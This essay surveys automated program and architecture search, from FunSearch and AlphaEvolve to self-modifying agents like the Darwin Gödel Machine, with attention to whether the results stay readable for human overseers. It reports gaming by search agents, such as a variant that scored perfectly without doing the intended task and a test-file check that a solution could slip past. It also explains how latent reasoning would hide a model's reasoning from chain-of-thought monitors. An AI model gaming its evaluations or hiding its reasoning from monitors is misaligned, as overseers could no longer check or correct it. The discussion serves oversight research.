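| Worse than expected | −1 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.34 |

DPO keeps making a good action more likely, but with less and less force, which Lu and colleagues call cautious optimism. If the probability of a bad action has already halved, DPO pushes it back up a little, which they call rollback. Both DPO and the network it imitates beat PPO on most of the robot tasks, although the network was trained only on Ant and neither was tuned further. DPO adds only a few lines to an existing PPO program.

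In this case people replaced the opaque component without any obvious loss. The two constants, 2 and 0.6, still have no derivation beyond fitting the learned curve, but a reader can see what each one does. The same approach would not work for DiscoRL as a whole, because nobody can plot a function of an entire stretch of experience, hundreds of predictions and a memory, but it might work for parts of it. It is uncertain how much performance people lose by restricting a search in this way. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, describe a severe lack of comparisons between the available methods.

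### From single architectures to design rules

Neural architecture search, which automates the choice of a network's layers and connections, became popular in about 2016. Early experiments needed hundreds of processors, but within about two years comparable experiments needed only one. Real and colleagues point out that these searches mostly rearranged sophisticated layers that experts had designed. So many of the possible arrangements were good that elaborate search methods were often only slightly better than random selection. The building blocks were familiar, but nothing in the resulting arrangement distinguished the choices that mattered from the accidental ones.

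Radosavovic and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Network Design Spaces*, proposed searching for a good family of networks instead of a single network. They started with a broad family, restricted it one step at a time, and compared the distribution of errors among networks from each version. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) goes through the steps. Making all stages of the network share the same value for two of the settings had no effect on performance, so the designers could fix those settings for free. Requiring later stages to be wider improved the typical network, and so did requiring them to be deeper. In the best networks, width also rose roughly in a straight line:

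width of block j ≈ c₀ + c_a × j

With c₀ = 32 and c_a = 16, for example, successive blocks would have widths of about 32, 48, 64 and 80. Networks from the final family, RegNet, were competitive with hand-designed ones. One had about two thirds as many weights as ResNet-50 and an error of 33.6% on a standard image test, compared with 35.0% for ResNet-50.

This pressure toward simplicity helps people directly by showing designers which choices they can ignore, whereas a penalty on size makes one design smaller. Others can also check the findings, and the textbook reports that the same principles held for larger networks. The method needs a family of architectures that a few numbers can describe, so it would be harder to apply to an agent that can write any architecture.

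### ASI-ARCH and its successors

ASI-ARCH, described by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, is a system of that less restricted kind. It uses language models to run a loop in which one part proposes an architecture, another implements and trains it, and a third analyses the results to inform the next proposal.

Xu and colleagues applied the system to linear attention. In a standard language model, attention stores a separate entry for every earlier token (a word or part of a word) and uses all of them to predict the next one, which takes a lot of computation for long texts. Linear attention compresses the earlier text into a memory of fixed size. The system ran 1,773 experiments and found 105 architectures that Xu and colleagues describe as state of the art.

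*ASI-Evolve* (2026) reports that 105 architectures from 1,773 attempts beat DeltaNet, a human-designed baseline, in a verification test. The researchers chose five of them for larger trials. The best one improved on DeltaNet by about one point, nearly three times the 0.34-point gain of Mamba2, another human design. With so many attempts, some candidates could have beaten the baseline because of a lucky training run, so the five larger trials are better evidence than the count of 105.

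Neither the count nor the gain measures how complex the architectures are or how easily people can understand them. In a test based on the RegNet method, researchers could find out which new components matter by removing each one in turn from the five best designs and retraining. This would take far more compute than deleting a redundant line from Lion, because each removal requires another training run.

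Follow-up work has widened the search. *ASI-Evolve* begins with about 150 notes from 100 research papers and also works on training data and training algorithms. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) organises several AI researchers around the same problem. It notes that linear attention architectures differ mainly in what the memory holds, how the model revises it and how the model retrieves information from it, and that each earlier human design changed only one or two of these. An engineer who receives 105 new architectures could sort them by these three features before reading any closely.

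### How a readable architecture can defeat inspection

A reader may understand every line of an architecture and still be unable to inspect the model it produces. Linear attention is a mild example. To investigate which earlier words influenced a standard model, a researcher can look at how much weight its attention gave to each stored entry. Linear attention keeps no separate entries to look up. Researchers can sometimes reconstruct each word's influence in other ways, but they have to build and test new tools to do so.

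The loss could be more serious for chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers. A person or another model can read this text for signs that the model intends to misbehave. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a paper by researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere, calls this a new and fragile opportunity for safety. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that a sufficiently hard task forces a model to do part of its reasoning in the text. A standard model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of calculation steps before it produces a token. To reason for longer, it has to write down an intermediate result and read it back.

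An architecture can remove this requirement. In latent reasoning, the model passes its internal state directly to the next step. In simplified code, where h is the output of the last layer and x is the next input, the two approaches look like this:

```
# reasoning in text
token = choose(h)
x = embed(token)

# reasoning in internal states
x = h
```

The second version is shorter and clearer, and a beginner could explain what it does, but the overseer can no longer read the intermediate steps. If the model has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, each written token carries at most about 17 bits. An internal state of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, almost 4,000 times as much, and none of it has to correspond to words.

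An automated search could easily make this change. A system like ASI-ARCH selects architectures for their performance, so it would favour the change if passing on more information improved the scores. A penalty on code length would favour it too. However, a person reviewing the architecture would have a good chance of noticing the change, because it affects only a few lines of code. This is a strong reason to keep architecture code readable.

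One response is to measure whether a search makes models' reasoning harder to monitor. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes asking a capable language model to grade written reasoning on legibility, meaning that a person can follow the text, and coverage, meaning that the text contains all the reasoning someone would need to reach the same answer. Developers could run this test on each new architecture and reject any that scored much worse than the previous one. Making the grade part of the fitness score would be riskier, since the search might then find models that write convincing explanations but reach their answers through reasoning that isn't in the text.

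*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) argues that this kind of monitoring can support a safety case only if advanced systems keep reasoning in text that people can monitor, or developers train another model to translate the systems' internal reasoning into such text. It also calls for tests of what a model can do without writing down its reasoning, because monitoring cannot catch a dangerous act that needs no written reasoning. Translation might allow developers to keep a more efficient architecture, but it would be difficult to check because nobody reads internal states fluently. An overseer would have to test the translation indirectly, for example by altering an internal state and checking whether the translation and the model's answer both change as expected.

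## Program search with language models

In the newest kind of program search, a language model proposes the changes to programs that genetic programming would make at random. The rest of the cycle is much the same, with a population of programs, a fitness score and selection. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes two main components, a generator (the language model) and an evaluator, which the user typically provides.

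### How a language model changes a program

Suppose a program loads parcels into vans. It gives each van with enough room a score and picks the van with the highest one. Its current rule is `item - space`, which favours the van with the least room to spare. A random mutation might turn this into `item * space` or `item - (space / 7)`. A language model instead receives the text of the rule and a request for a better one, and might write:

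```
gap = space - item
if gap < 0.02 * van_size:
    return 100
return -abs(gap - typical_item)
```

Most programmers could work out that the rule is to fill a van if the parcel fits almost exactly, and otherwise to try to leave room for another typical parcel. The model learned from code that people wrote for other people to read, so it tends to produce descriptive names and familiar structures. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) points out that traditional genetic programming has no such bias. But the new rule contains no explanation of why the threshold is 0.02 and not 0.05.

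The same bias narrows the search. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models mutate small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change, so selection played no part. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the mutations returned to a program structure that had already appeared. Random subtree mutation did not converge in a comparable way.

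Familiar names can also mislead. Brown, He and colleagues (2025), in *Even with AI, Bijection Discovery is Still Hard*, used the open-source system OpenEvolve to look for bijections, rules that pair up the members of two sets with none left over. On one problem, some of the models' responses gave the name of a known bijection to the wrong rule. A reader who trusted the name would have misunderstood the program, a risk that unlabelled trees don't carry.

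### FunSearch

FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues built at Google DeepMind, produced new results on the cap set problem. A cap set is a collection of points with coordinates 0, 1 or 2 in which no three lie on a line, where lines may wrap around from 2 back to 0. In two dimensions, the largest cap set has four of the nine points, such as (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1). Adding (2,2) would put three points on a diagonal. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points, and mathematicians know the largest possible size only up to six dimensions.

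FunSearch starts from a skeleton, a program that people write and the search leaves alone except for one function. In simplified form, the skeleton for cap sets looks like this:

```
def solve(n):
    cap_set = []
    for point in highest_priority_first(all_points(n)):
        if makes_no_line(point, cap_set):
            cap_set.append(point)
    return cap_set

def priority(point):
    return 0        # the search rewrites only this function
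```

`solve` checks each point before adding it, so it can only produce a valid cap set, whatever `priority` returns. People can therefore trust the result without understanding the evolved function.

Each cycle of the search has four steps:

1. The system picks two versions of the function from its database, favouring those with high scores.
2. It puts them into a prompt as `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`, with the better one second, and adds an empty function called `priority_v2`.
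3. The language model fills in the empty function.
4. The system runs the new function inside the skeleton. It discards functions that fail or take too long, and stores the others with their scores.

The system also applies mild parsimony pressure, favouring shorter programs among those with identical scores on every input. Within each such group, a program's chance of selection is proportional to e^(s/T), where s runs from 0 for the longest program to 1 for the shortest, and T is a setting. With T = 1, the shortest program is about 2.7 times as likely to be picked as the longest. Unlike a penalty on size, this rule never gives up performance for brevity, because it only compares programs with equal scores.

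FunSearch found a cap set of 512 points in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs found a set of that size. When Romera-Paredes and colleagues read the function that produced it, they saw that a point's priority depended on whether the same number appeared at matching positions counted from the start and the end of its coordinates. They simplified the code by hand and obtained an explicit construction of the set.

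Reading a program helped even more in the related problem of estimating the capacity, which measures how fast cap sets grow as the dimension increases. A cap set of s points in n dimensions proves that the capacity is at least s^(1/n), so 512 points in eight dimensions give a lower bound of about 2.18. The best lower bounds come from admissible sets, which specify how to combine small cap sets into large ones. FunSearch found an admissible set with 12 coordinates that raised the lower bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184.

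The researchers noticed that the code for this set handled the coordinates in four groups of three: 0, 4 and 8 together, then 1, 5 and 9, and so on. They checked the set and found that rotating the three coordinates within any group left it unchanged. They then restricted FunSearch to sets with this kind of symmetry. The search space became small enough for them to go up to 24 coordinates, which raised the bound to 2.2202. More than four fifths of the total gain therefore came after people had read the program and used what they learned. The true capacity could still be much higher, since the best upper bound is 2.756.

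Romera-Paredes and colleagues describe FunSearch's programs as clearly easier to read than a list of numbers. This is a weak test, since the 24-coordinate set has 237,984 members and a few lines of code generate it. The readers were also experts working on a single short function, and they had written the comments in one of the published examples themselves. Still, they learned something about the problem from reading the programs that they could not have learned from the score alone.

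### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, can evolve entire codebases as well as single functions (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). It uses a fast model to try many ideas and a stronger one for deeper suggestions. One of its programs runs in Borg, the system that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), describes this program as a simple rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources. Google had been using the program for more than a year when the announcement was published.

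Google values the rule partly because people can read it. The announcement lists the advantages of readable code as "interpretability, debuggability, predictability and ease of deployment". If jobs start piling up on the wrong machines, an engineer can work through the rule with the numbers from that incident and find the term responsible. If a neural network assigned the jobs, the engineer might only be able to switch it off. These reasons are commercial, so a company may choose legible code even when no safety rule requires it, which is encouraging for overseers. The incentive is weaker where an unreadable program performs much better.

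AlphaEvolve's other products are probably harder to read. The system sped up a key calculation in training Google's Gemini models by 23%, which cut their total training time by 1%, so its output already helps build successor systems. It also optimised low-level graphics-chip instructions that engineers don't usually edit directly. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) quotes the company's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, describing a circuit design "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went straight into the next generation of Google's AI chips.

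A counterintuitive circuit may be less worrying than a counterintuitive scheduler because engineers can state exactly what an arithmetic circuit should compute and check a new design against that. When AlphaEvolve rewrote an earlier circuit, the new design had to pass such checks. Nobody has an equally precise definition of good scheduling, so engineers have a greater need to understand a scheduling rule.

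### What happens during a search

Successful programs chosen as examples may not be typical. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu et al., 2026) presents EvoTrace, a dataset of complete records from 121 searches. The searches used four frameworks (OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve) and five language models. Each lasted 100 iterations, and together they produced 10,672 different programs. Six of the 16 tasks were mathematical problems in Python, such as packing circles into a square. The other ten were C++ problems with open-ended scoring from AtCoder, a programming contest site.

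On the mathematical tasks, the best program's median length grew to 1.33 times that of the starting program, and its number of numeric constants grew to 1.70 times. On the contest problems, which started from much longer programs, the length and number of constants hardly changed.

Pelleriti and colleagues sorted every edit into one or more of nine types:

| Type of edit | What it does | Example from the searches |
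|---|---|---|
| Hyperparameter tuning | Changes numbers or settings only | A slightly different cooling rate in a random search |
| Local refinement | Adjusts an existing routine | A bonus for cells at the boundary |
| Architectural change | Replaces a core part with a different approach | A formula in place of trying every graph size |
| Composition | Adds a part beside the existing ones | An extra way to swap items in a plan |
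| Efficiency | Gets the same result at lower cost | A partial sort in place of a full one |
| Bug fix | Corrects a fault | A check that a helper function succeeded |
| Pruning | Removes a part | Deleting the final phase of an optimisation |
| Refactor | Reorganises code without changing behaviour | Moving a definition above its first use |
| External dependency | Adds or removes a library | Importing JAX and Optax, two numerical libraries |

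A language model labelled the edits. The first author labelled 200 edits without seeing the model's answers, and chose exactly the same set of labels as the model for 74.5% of them.

Hyperparameter tuning was the most common type of edit, but other types were more likely to help. The odds of a better score were 3.58 times as high for edits that added or removed a library, 1.61 times for efficiency edits and 1.55 times for architectural changes. A library call can make a program easier to read by replacing a page of code, but the program then depends on code outside its own text, which may change with the next version of the library.

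The searches also repeated themselves. In the median run, about 30% of added lines matched lines deleted earlier in the program's lineage, its chain of parent versions. The paper describes these as exact copies, but according to its appendix, the count also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, and changes to comments or spacing. In one search for well-spaced points, an edit changed a cooling rate from 0.99992 to 0.99988. The old line came back four iterations later, disappeared again, and returned a second time. The share of such lines grew during 118 of the 121 runs.

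### Constants that only a search can explain

Pelleriti and colleagues tuned the numerical constants in 36 programs from the middle of runs to find out how much of the progress came from better values. A language model picked out up to eight constants in each program and suggested a range for each. Bayesian optimisation, a standard method, then tried 24 combinations, using earlier results to choose most of them. The rest of the program stayed fixed.

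This tuning improved 22 of the 36 programs. The researchers also compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best program from the same run, and 13 did as well or better. In one run, evolution reached a score of 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning a program from the middle of that run gave 0.886. On the mathematical tasks, much of the late evolution therefore amounted to adjusting numbers slowly.

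Program search would be more legible if the search settled the program's structure first and an ordinary optimiser then set the constants. An overseer would have a list of the constants, the range the optimiser tried for each, and the score of each combination. This record would still not be a derivation of the constants, but it would be much more informative than finding 0.99992 in the code. Pelleriti and colleagues suggest a similar separation, mainly to make comparisons between systems fairer.

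A constant may also fit the tests but not the underlying problem. During a contest task the search uses only a public score, so the researchers ran the best programs from 30 combinations of framework and problem on AtCoder's private tests. By their count, the private score improved in nine cases, fell in nine despite a better public score, and did not change in the other twelve. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610. Someone reading ShinkaEvolve's program could not have known which details were there only because they suited the public tests.

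Some details of a program found by search may have no particular reason. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 moments at which a search had found a new best program and, for each, gave a language model the same prompt ten more times. The resulting programs almost always ran but almost never matched the original, and their median score was 76% of the original's. The prompt led fairly reliably to a decent program, but the exact text was one of many it could have produced.

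### How this differs from bloat

Growth of a third is mild compared with the bloat of evolved program trees, in which nearly all the code could end up doing nothing. A language model has no built-in tendency to surround useful code with code that has no effect, and it can delete a whole phase of a program in one edit.

But these runs were short. The best program on a mathematical task was typically only six edits away from the starting program, so growth of a third amounts to roughly 5% per edit. If that rate continued for 100 edits, the program would be more than 100 times its original length. Growth may well level off long before then, but searches of 100 iterations are too short to show whether it does. The argument that long programs with a given score outnumber short ones applies here too, although language models sample programs very unevenly.

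Programs from these searches are also hard to read for a different reason than bloated trees, where the main difficulty is finding the few parts that matter. Most lines in these programs probably have an understandable purpose, but the constants are unexplained and the final code does not record what else the search tried. A maintainer considering a cooling rate of 0.99988 cannot tell from the code that the search already tried it.

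An overseer can recover part of this history from the recorded lineage with little effort. On the contest problems, the median winning program had four edits behind it, which an overseer could read in one sitting. The lineage omits the failed attempts, which are among the roughly 100 programs in the run, most of which did not lead to the winning program.

### Asking for simple programs

Language models follow written instructions, so people can also ask them for simple code. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, did this in his autoresearch project (2026). A coding agent edits a short script that trains a small language model, runs the training for five minutes, and keeps or discards the change. The main score is how well the model predicts text it has not seen, in bits per byte. Karpathy also instructs the agent to consider simplicity. An improvement of 0.001 is probably not worth 20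 added lines of awkward code, but the agent should definitely keep the same improvement if it comes from deleting code. It should also keep a much simpler script that performs about equally well.

The first example implies a penalty for each added line. If 20 lines outweigh a gain of 0.001, the penalty is more than 0.00005 per line, which a programmer could use as the coefficient in ordinary parsimony pressure. But the instruction is about awkwardness as well as length, so an agent that understood it would not replace a clear loop with a cryptic one-line trick.

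There is little evidence on whether agents consistently apply a preference for simple code, and the closest experiment is discouraging. Brown and colleagues had a language model rate programs from 0 to 1, with high ratings for simple, intuitive programs and low ratings for convoluted ones or those with many special cases. The model also judged whether a program cheated and whether it matched its own description. When it evaluated the same program repeatedly, its scores covered the entire range. Comparing two versions of a script, as an agent might, may be easier than scoring one program in isolation, but an overseer still should not assume that a search has favoured simple code just because someone asked it to.

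Brown and colleagues suggest using language models to filter out unacceptable programs instead of scoring them. Some programs in their work listed every member of both sets and paired them in order. This gets a perfect score, but a mathematician learns nothing from it. After they prohibited it, a search on another problem produced a program that looked up a suitable partner for each item, which was nearly as useless. Both kinds of program are simple and easy to read, so a preference for simplicity would not have removed them. A person reading the code could reject them at once, and the researchers recommend that an expert regularly inspect the best programs.

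### Tools for reading a search

Regular inspection is hard when a search produces hundreds of programs. Liang, He and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMaestro*, showed eight engineers and researchers a finished search of about 50 programs in ShinkaEvolve's own web interface. One participant complained that there was a lot of information but "none of it helps me understand". Two participants found the short descriptions of each edit most useful, but the interface made these hard to find. An expert on the research team had been copying code into ChatGPT to ask what the idea was, and keeping a list of interesting programs, by number, on paper.

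The EvoMaestro tool draws the search as a tree that grows outwards from the starting programs. It groups programs by the reasoning the language model gave for them, so two programs with the same idea can appear together even if their code looks different. By default it highlights any program that scores at least 15% better than its parent. A user can ask a chat assistant to explain a program or compare two, and can then suggest a change, merge two programs or stop the search from building on one.

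Liang and colleagues compared EvoMaestro with ShinkaEvolve's interface in a study with 12 people, who each used both tools. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their ability to understand the search at an average of 6.20 with EvoMaestro and 4.65 with ShinkaEvolve's interface. Their median mental workload was also lower with EvoMaestro, at 3.08 compared with 4.25, although they reported putting in about the same effort with both.

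These ratings measure how well people felt they understood. The participants also had to describe the main strategies and find programs that exploited weaknesses in the scoring, but the published results do not include how often they were right. A fluent assistant might also make people overconfident. Participants rated the chat assistant higher than any other feature, and Liang and colleagues warn that its explanations may be plausible but incorrect. The same risk applies to *EvoSpeak* (Xu, Liu and Ong, 2025), which uses a language model to turn the large trees produced by genetic programming into plain-language reports.

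In a longer demonstration of what a person can contribute, the team's expert spent about 16 hours over seven days using EvoMaestro, without writing any code, to improve a program that routes traffic in a computing cluster. He noticed that the best programs stopped after at most 20 seconds although the rules allowed 50, and told the system to have them keep searching until just before the limit. That raised the best score from about 44,000 to 44,500, and later merges and automatic runs raised it to 45,800. As a co-author he was unusually motivated, and there was no comparison run to show how far the search would have got without him.

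EvoReplay, the software that Pelleriti and colleagues released with their dataset, lets people check explanations by experiment. It can restore any point in a recorded search, remove part of a program or change a constant, and rerun the original tests. If an assistant says that a program works because of a bonus for boundary cells, an overseer can delete the bonus and look at the score.

Scale is a problem for both tools. The EvoMaestro demonstration involved just over 200 programs, while the FunSearch results took about a million samples. Grouping programs by behaviour could reduce the number a person has to read. In one of Brown and colleagues' searches, 73 programs computed only 26 different functions, so a person could read one program from each group and skip the other 47.

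People can also choose a search method that leaves less history. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods on nine mathematical problems, giving each method $20. One simple method asked a language model for many independent programs and took the best, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The other showed the model a random selection of earlier programs that had run successfully, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six. When independent sampling works well enough, an overseer needs to read only the prompt, the tests and the winning program, because that program has no ancestors.

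## Agents that rewrite their own code

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve search for programs other than themselves. But a coding agent is also a program, so it can run the same kind of search on its own code, with each version writing the next.

### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the strictest design for a self-modifying agent, a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved that the rewrite will help. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on self-referential statements inspired it.

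The machine starts with a problem solver and a proof searcher. The proof searcher works from axioms, which are statements it takes as given. They describe the hardware, the machine's own code, whatever its designers know about the environment, and a measure of success called utility. Typically this is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life:

utility = E[r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T)]

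Here r is the reward at each time step, t is the current step, T is the last step and E is the expected value. The proof searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it now gives a higher utility than keeping the current code. Keeping the current code includes the option of searching further, so the proof must show that this rewrite is better than waiting for another. Once the searcher finds such a program and proof, the machine switches to the new program, which may replace all of the machine's code, including the proof searcher.

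Suppose the machine adds up the numbers from 1 to 1,000 whenever a user asks, and loses one unit of reward for each step. A loop takes 1,000 steps, while the formula n(n + 1)/2 takes three. If installing the formula takes 5,000 steps, the switch saves steps overall after six requests. The proof therefore needs an axiom implying that the machine can expect at least six more requests.

Requiring the machine to prove that each rewrite is an improvement would give an overseer a checkable reason for every change. Each line of the proof is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a simple program can check the proof, and the overseer doesn't need to understand the new code. The overseer would still have to read the axioms carefully. If the axioms define the wrong goal, the machine can correctly prove that a harmful rewrite is an improvement.

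Nobody has built a Gödel machine at scale. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine would have to ignore some good changes because it could not prove they were good. A more serious obstacle is the difficulty of describing a language model's behavior formally. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, give the example of a new testing tool for a coding agent, which may help or confuse the agent depending on the task and on how developers trained its language model. A proof would need axioms that capture how billions of weights respond to the tool, and nobody knows how to write useful ones. AI systems have become very good at finding proofs, but they would still need those axioms. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that a feasible version was not possible until powerful language-model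 agents arrived, and the best-known system to follow does not require proof.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

That system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, changes its code first and tests the result afterwards. It starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model and a simple scaffold with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. It then repeats these steps:

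1. It picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A second language model reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent carries out the proposal on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
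5. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The chance of picking an agent as a parent is proportional to this weight:

weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + working children)

An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four working children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that solves 30% and has no children gets about 0.12, so the system is slightly more likely to pick the weaker agent.

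The underlying model's weights never changed. The agents changed only their scaffold, and they could not alter the archive or the rule for picking parents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, made the edits.

A run on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, took about two weeks, cost about $22,000 and produced 80 new agents. The share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50%. A leading open-source agent that people had designed for the same model solved 51% of the same 200 problems. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

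Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts of it disabled. The Polyglot figures below come from a subset of 50 exercises, on which the starting agent scored 14%.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, so each agent builds on the latest one | 23.0% | 14.0% |

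The third row suggests that agents got better at editing agents as they got better at programming. The exact gaps are less certain because the researchers report repeat runs only for the full system on Polyglot, where three runs averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

### Reading the edits

Only six of the edits led to the best SWE-bench agent:

| Edit | Change to the scaffold |
|---|---|
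| 1 | Rejects a solution that is empty or changes only test files, and allows up to three attempts |
| 2 | Lets the model view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file |
| 3 | Lets the model replace one exact piece of text instead of overwriting the file |
| 4 | Summarises older messages when the conversation becomes too long for the model |
| 5 | Collects up to three solutions, tests each one and asks a model to choose |
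| 6 | Shows the model its earlier attempts and their test results, and asks a model to choose only if the best scores tie |

Each edit is a diff, a list of the lines removed and added between two versions, which a programmer could read in a few minutes. Based on the line numbers in the published diffs, the agent's main file grew from 203 to 347 lines. The six edits added a net 308 lines to three files, plus 196 lines of tests. That is substantial growth, but it came with a large gain in performance, and a person can read the added code in an afternoon.

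A careful reader can also find faults in these edits. Edit 1 treats a file as a test if its path begins with `tests/` or `test_`, or ends with `_test.py`. The path `lib/tests/test_io.py` fits none of these patterns, so a solution that changes only that file would be counted as a real one. No later edit corrects this. Edit 5 introduces a limit of three solutions, but edit 1 had already limited the agent to three attempts, so the new limit has no effect with the default settings.

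It is much harder to work out why the six edits together raise the score from 20% to 50%. In the lineage that Zhang and colleagues plot, the agents at iterations 4 and 56 scored below their parents, yet both are ancestors of the best agent. Those two edits may have become useful only in combination with later ones, or the agents may have scored low by chance. An agent that can solve half of all such problems will score outside the range of about 43% to 57% on a random set of 60 a third of the time.

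An overseer could remove one edit at a time and repeat the tests, which cost about $350 per 60 tasks with this model. But edit 5 rewrites parts of edit 1, and edit 6 rewrites parts of edit 5, so some edits cannot be removed on their own.

An edit's description is also a poor guide to its effect. Edit 3 produced agent 24, the ancestor of many later improvements. The researchers found that implementations of the same idea, more precise file editing, could perform very differently.

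A scaffold's effect also depends on the model it runs. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the six edits raised the SWE-bench score from 19% to 59.5%. With o3-mini, an OpenAI model, the same code raised it only from 23% to 33%. The best Polyglot scaffold added barely a point with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers take these results as evidence that the improvements carry over to other models. That is fair for SWE-bench, but nobody could have predicted the size of the gains by reading the scaffold, because the gains depend on the model's unreadable weights.

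### Agents that also change how they improve

In the Darwin Gödel Machine, people wrote the step that proposes improvements, and the agents could not change it. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) made this step editable too. A hyperagent is a single program containing a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which modifies both. The first meta agent received little more than an instruction to modify any part of the code. It could not change the language model, the tasks, the scoring or, in the main experiments, how parents were chosen.

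The researchers ran the system on two tasks at once, predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers and writing reward functions to train a simulated robot. They then tested whether the resulting meta agents could build a good agent for a third task, grading solutions to olympiad math problems.

| What they transferred to the new job | Median gain in grading accuracy after 50 attempts |
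|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| The task agent only | 10 points |
| The meta agent only | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the procedure for making edits. The size of the gain is partly misleading because the starting agents scored zero for giving answers in the wrong format. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 iterations, those starting from scratch reached 61% and the transferred ones 64%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The transferred procedure may mostly have helped agents improve sooner.

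Much of what the meta agents built is easy to read. They wrote code to track scores and kept a memory file in plain English on which generations had done well and why. But readable text can be wrong. One published function contains the comment "Analyze recent evaluations" above a line that takes the last ten files from a list. Python's file search does not sort that list by date, so the ten files may not be recent. The memory file also contains explanations that would need testing, such as the claim that friendly wording in a prompt had made the agent accept too many papers.

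*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, warns that as self-improvement becomes more open-ended, people need to do more to keep it from degenerating. The hyperagents' paper reviewer, for example, at one point accepted 99% of papers and was right only 49% of the time. The meta agent had written a check for lopsided answers, and after it corrected the problem, accuracy rose to 63%.

Some edits changed instructions to the language model instead of program logic, and their effects can be harder to predict. In a separate run, a hyperagent raised the accuracy of a human-designed grader on the full benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%. The grader can award 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. One edit tells the model that a 6 should be rare, at about 5% of solutions. The last edit leaves that instruction in place but adds that most good solutions have minor gaps and should get a 6. Both instructions are easy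 to understand, but an overseer would have to run an experiment to find out how the model reconciles them.

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues let the agents rewrite the rule for picking parents. The agents began with random selection and added bonuses for exploration, diversity, recent agents and top scorers. Their rules reached an average test score of 0.491, compared with 0.428 for random selection and 0.532 for a simpler human-written rule. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the researchers think the added complexity and sensitivity of the agents' rules limited their performance. The extra code resembles bloat because it brought no measurable advantage over the simpler rule.

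Zhang and colleagues warn that self-modifying agents could evolve far faster than people can audit or interpret them. They ran their agents in isolated environments and published logs of every prompt, tool call, code change and failure, but they expect safeguards like these to become harder to rely on as the agents become more capable.

### Lineage records as a safeguard

A lineage record lets an overseer find the edit that introduced a behaviour, compare the versions before and after it, and return to the earlier one. In a separate experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a variant two edits from the starting agent achieved a perfect score without doing what the researchers intended. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* reports that the lineage record helped them trace this quickly.

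An agent's chain of parents may not show where an idea came from. A hyperagent can read notes in its memory and the whole archive, including agents that are not its ancestors. The best grader in one run appears to be the product of only five edits, but Zhang and colleagues report that insights and tools from earlier generations inspired those edits. To reconstruct the reasons for an edit, an overseer would also need to know what the agent had read before making it. The published logs contain this information, but they are far longer than the five diffs.

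Other designs make the record harder to keep. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two. Gödel Agent uses monkey patching, which replaces parts of a program while it is running. Comparing the program's files before and after would not show these changes unless the agent also saved them. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while it works on a task, so overseers may not have approved the version that finishes the task. Both systems would have to record changes as they happen.

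The survey also covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses lineages to guide its search. It rates each agent by the productivity of its clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. To understand why the system kept a mediocre agent, an overseer would have to look at what its descendants achieved, because the agent's own score would not explain the choice.

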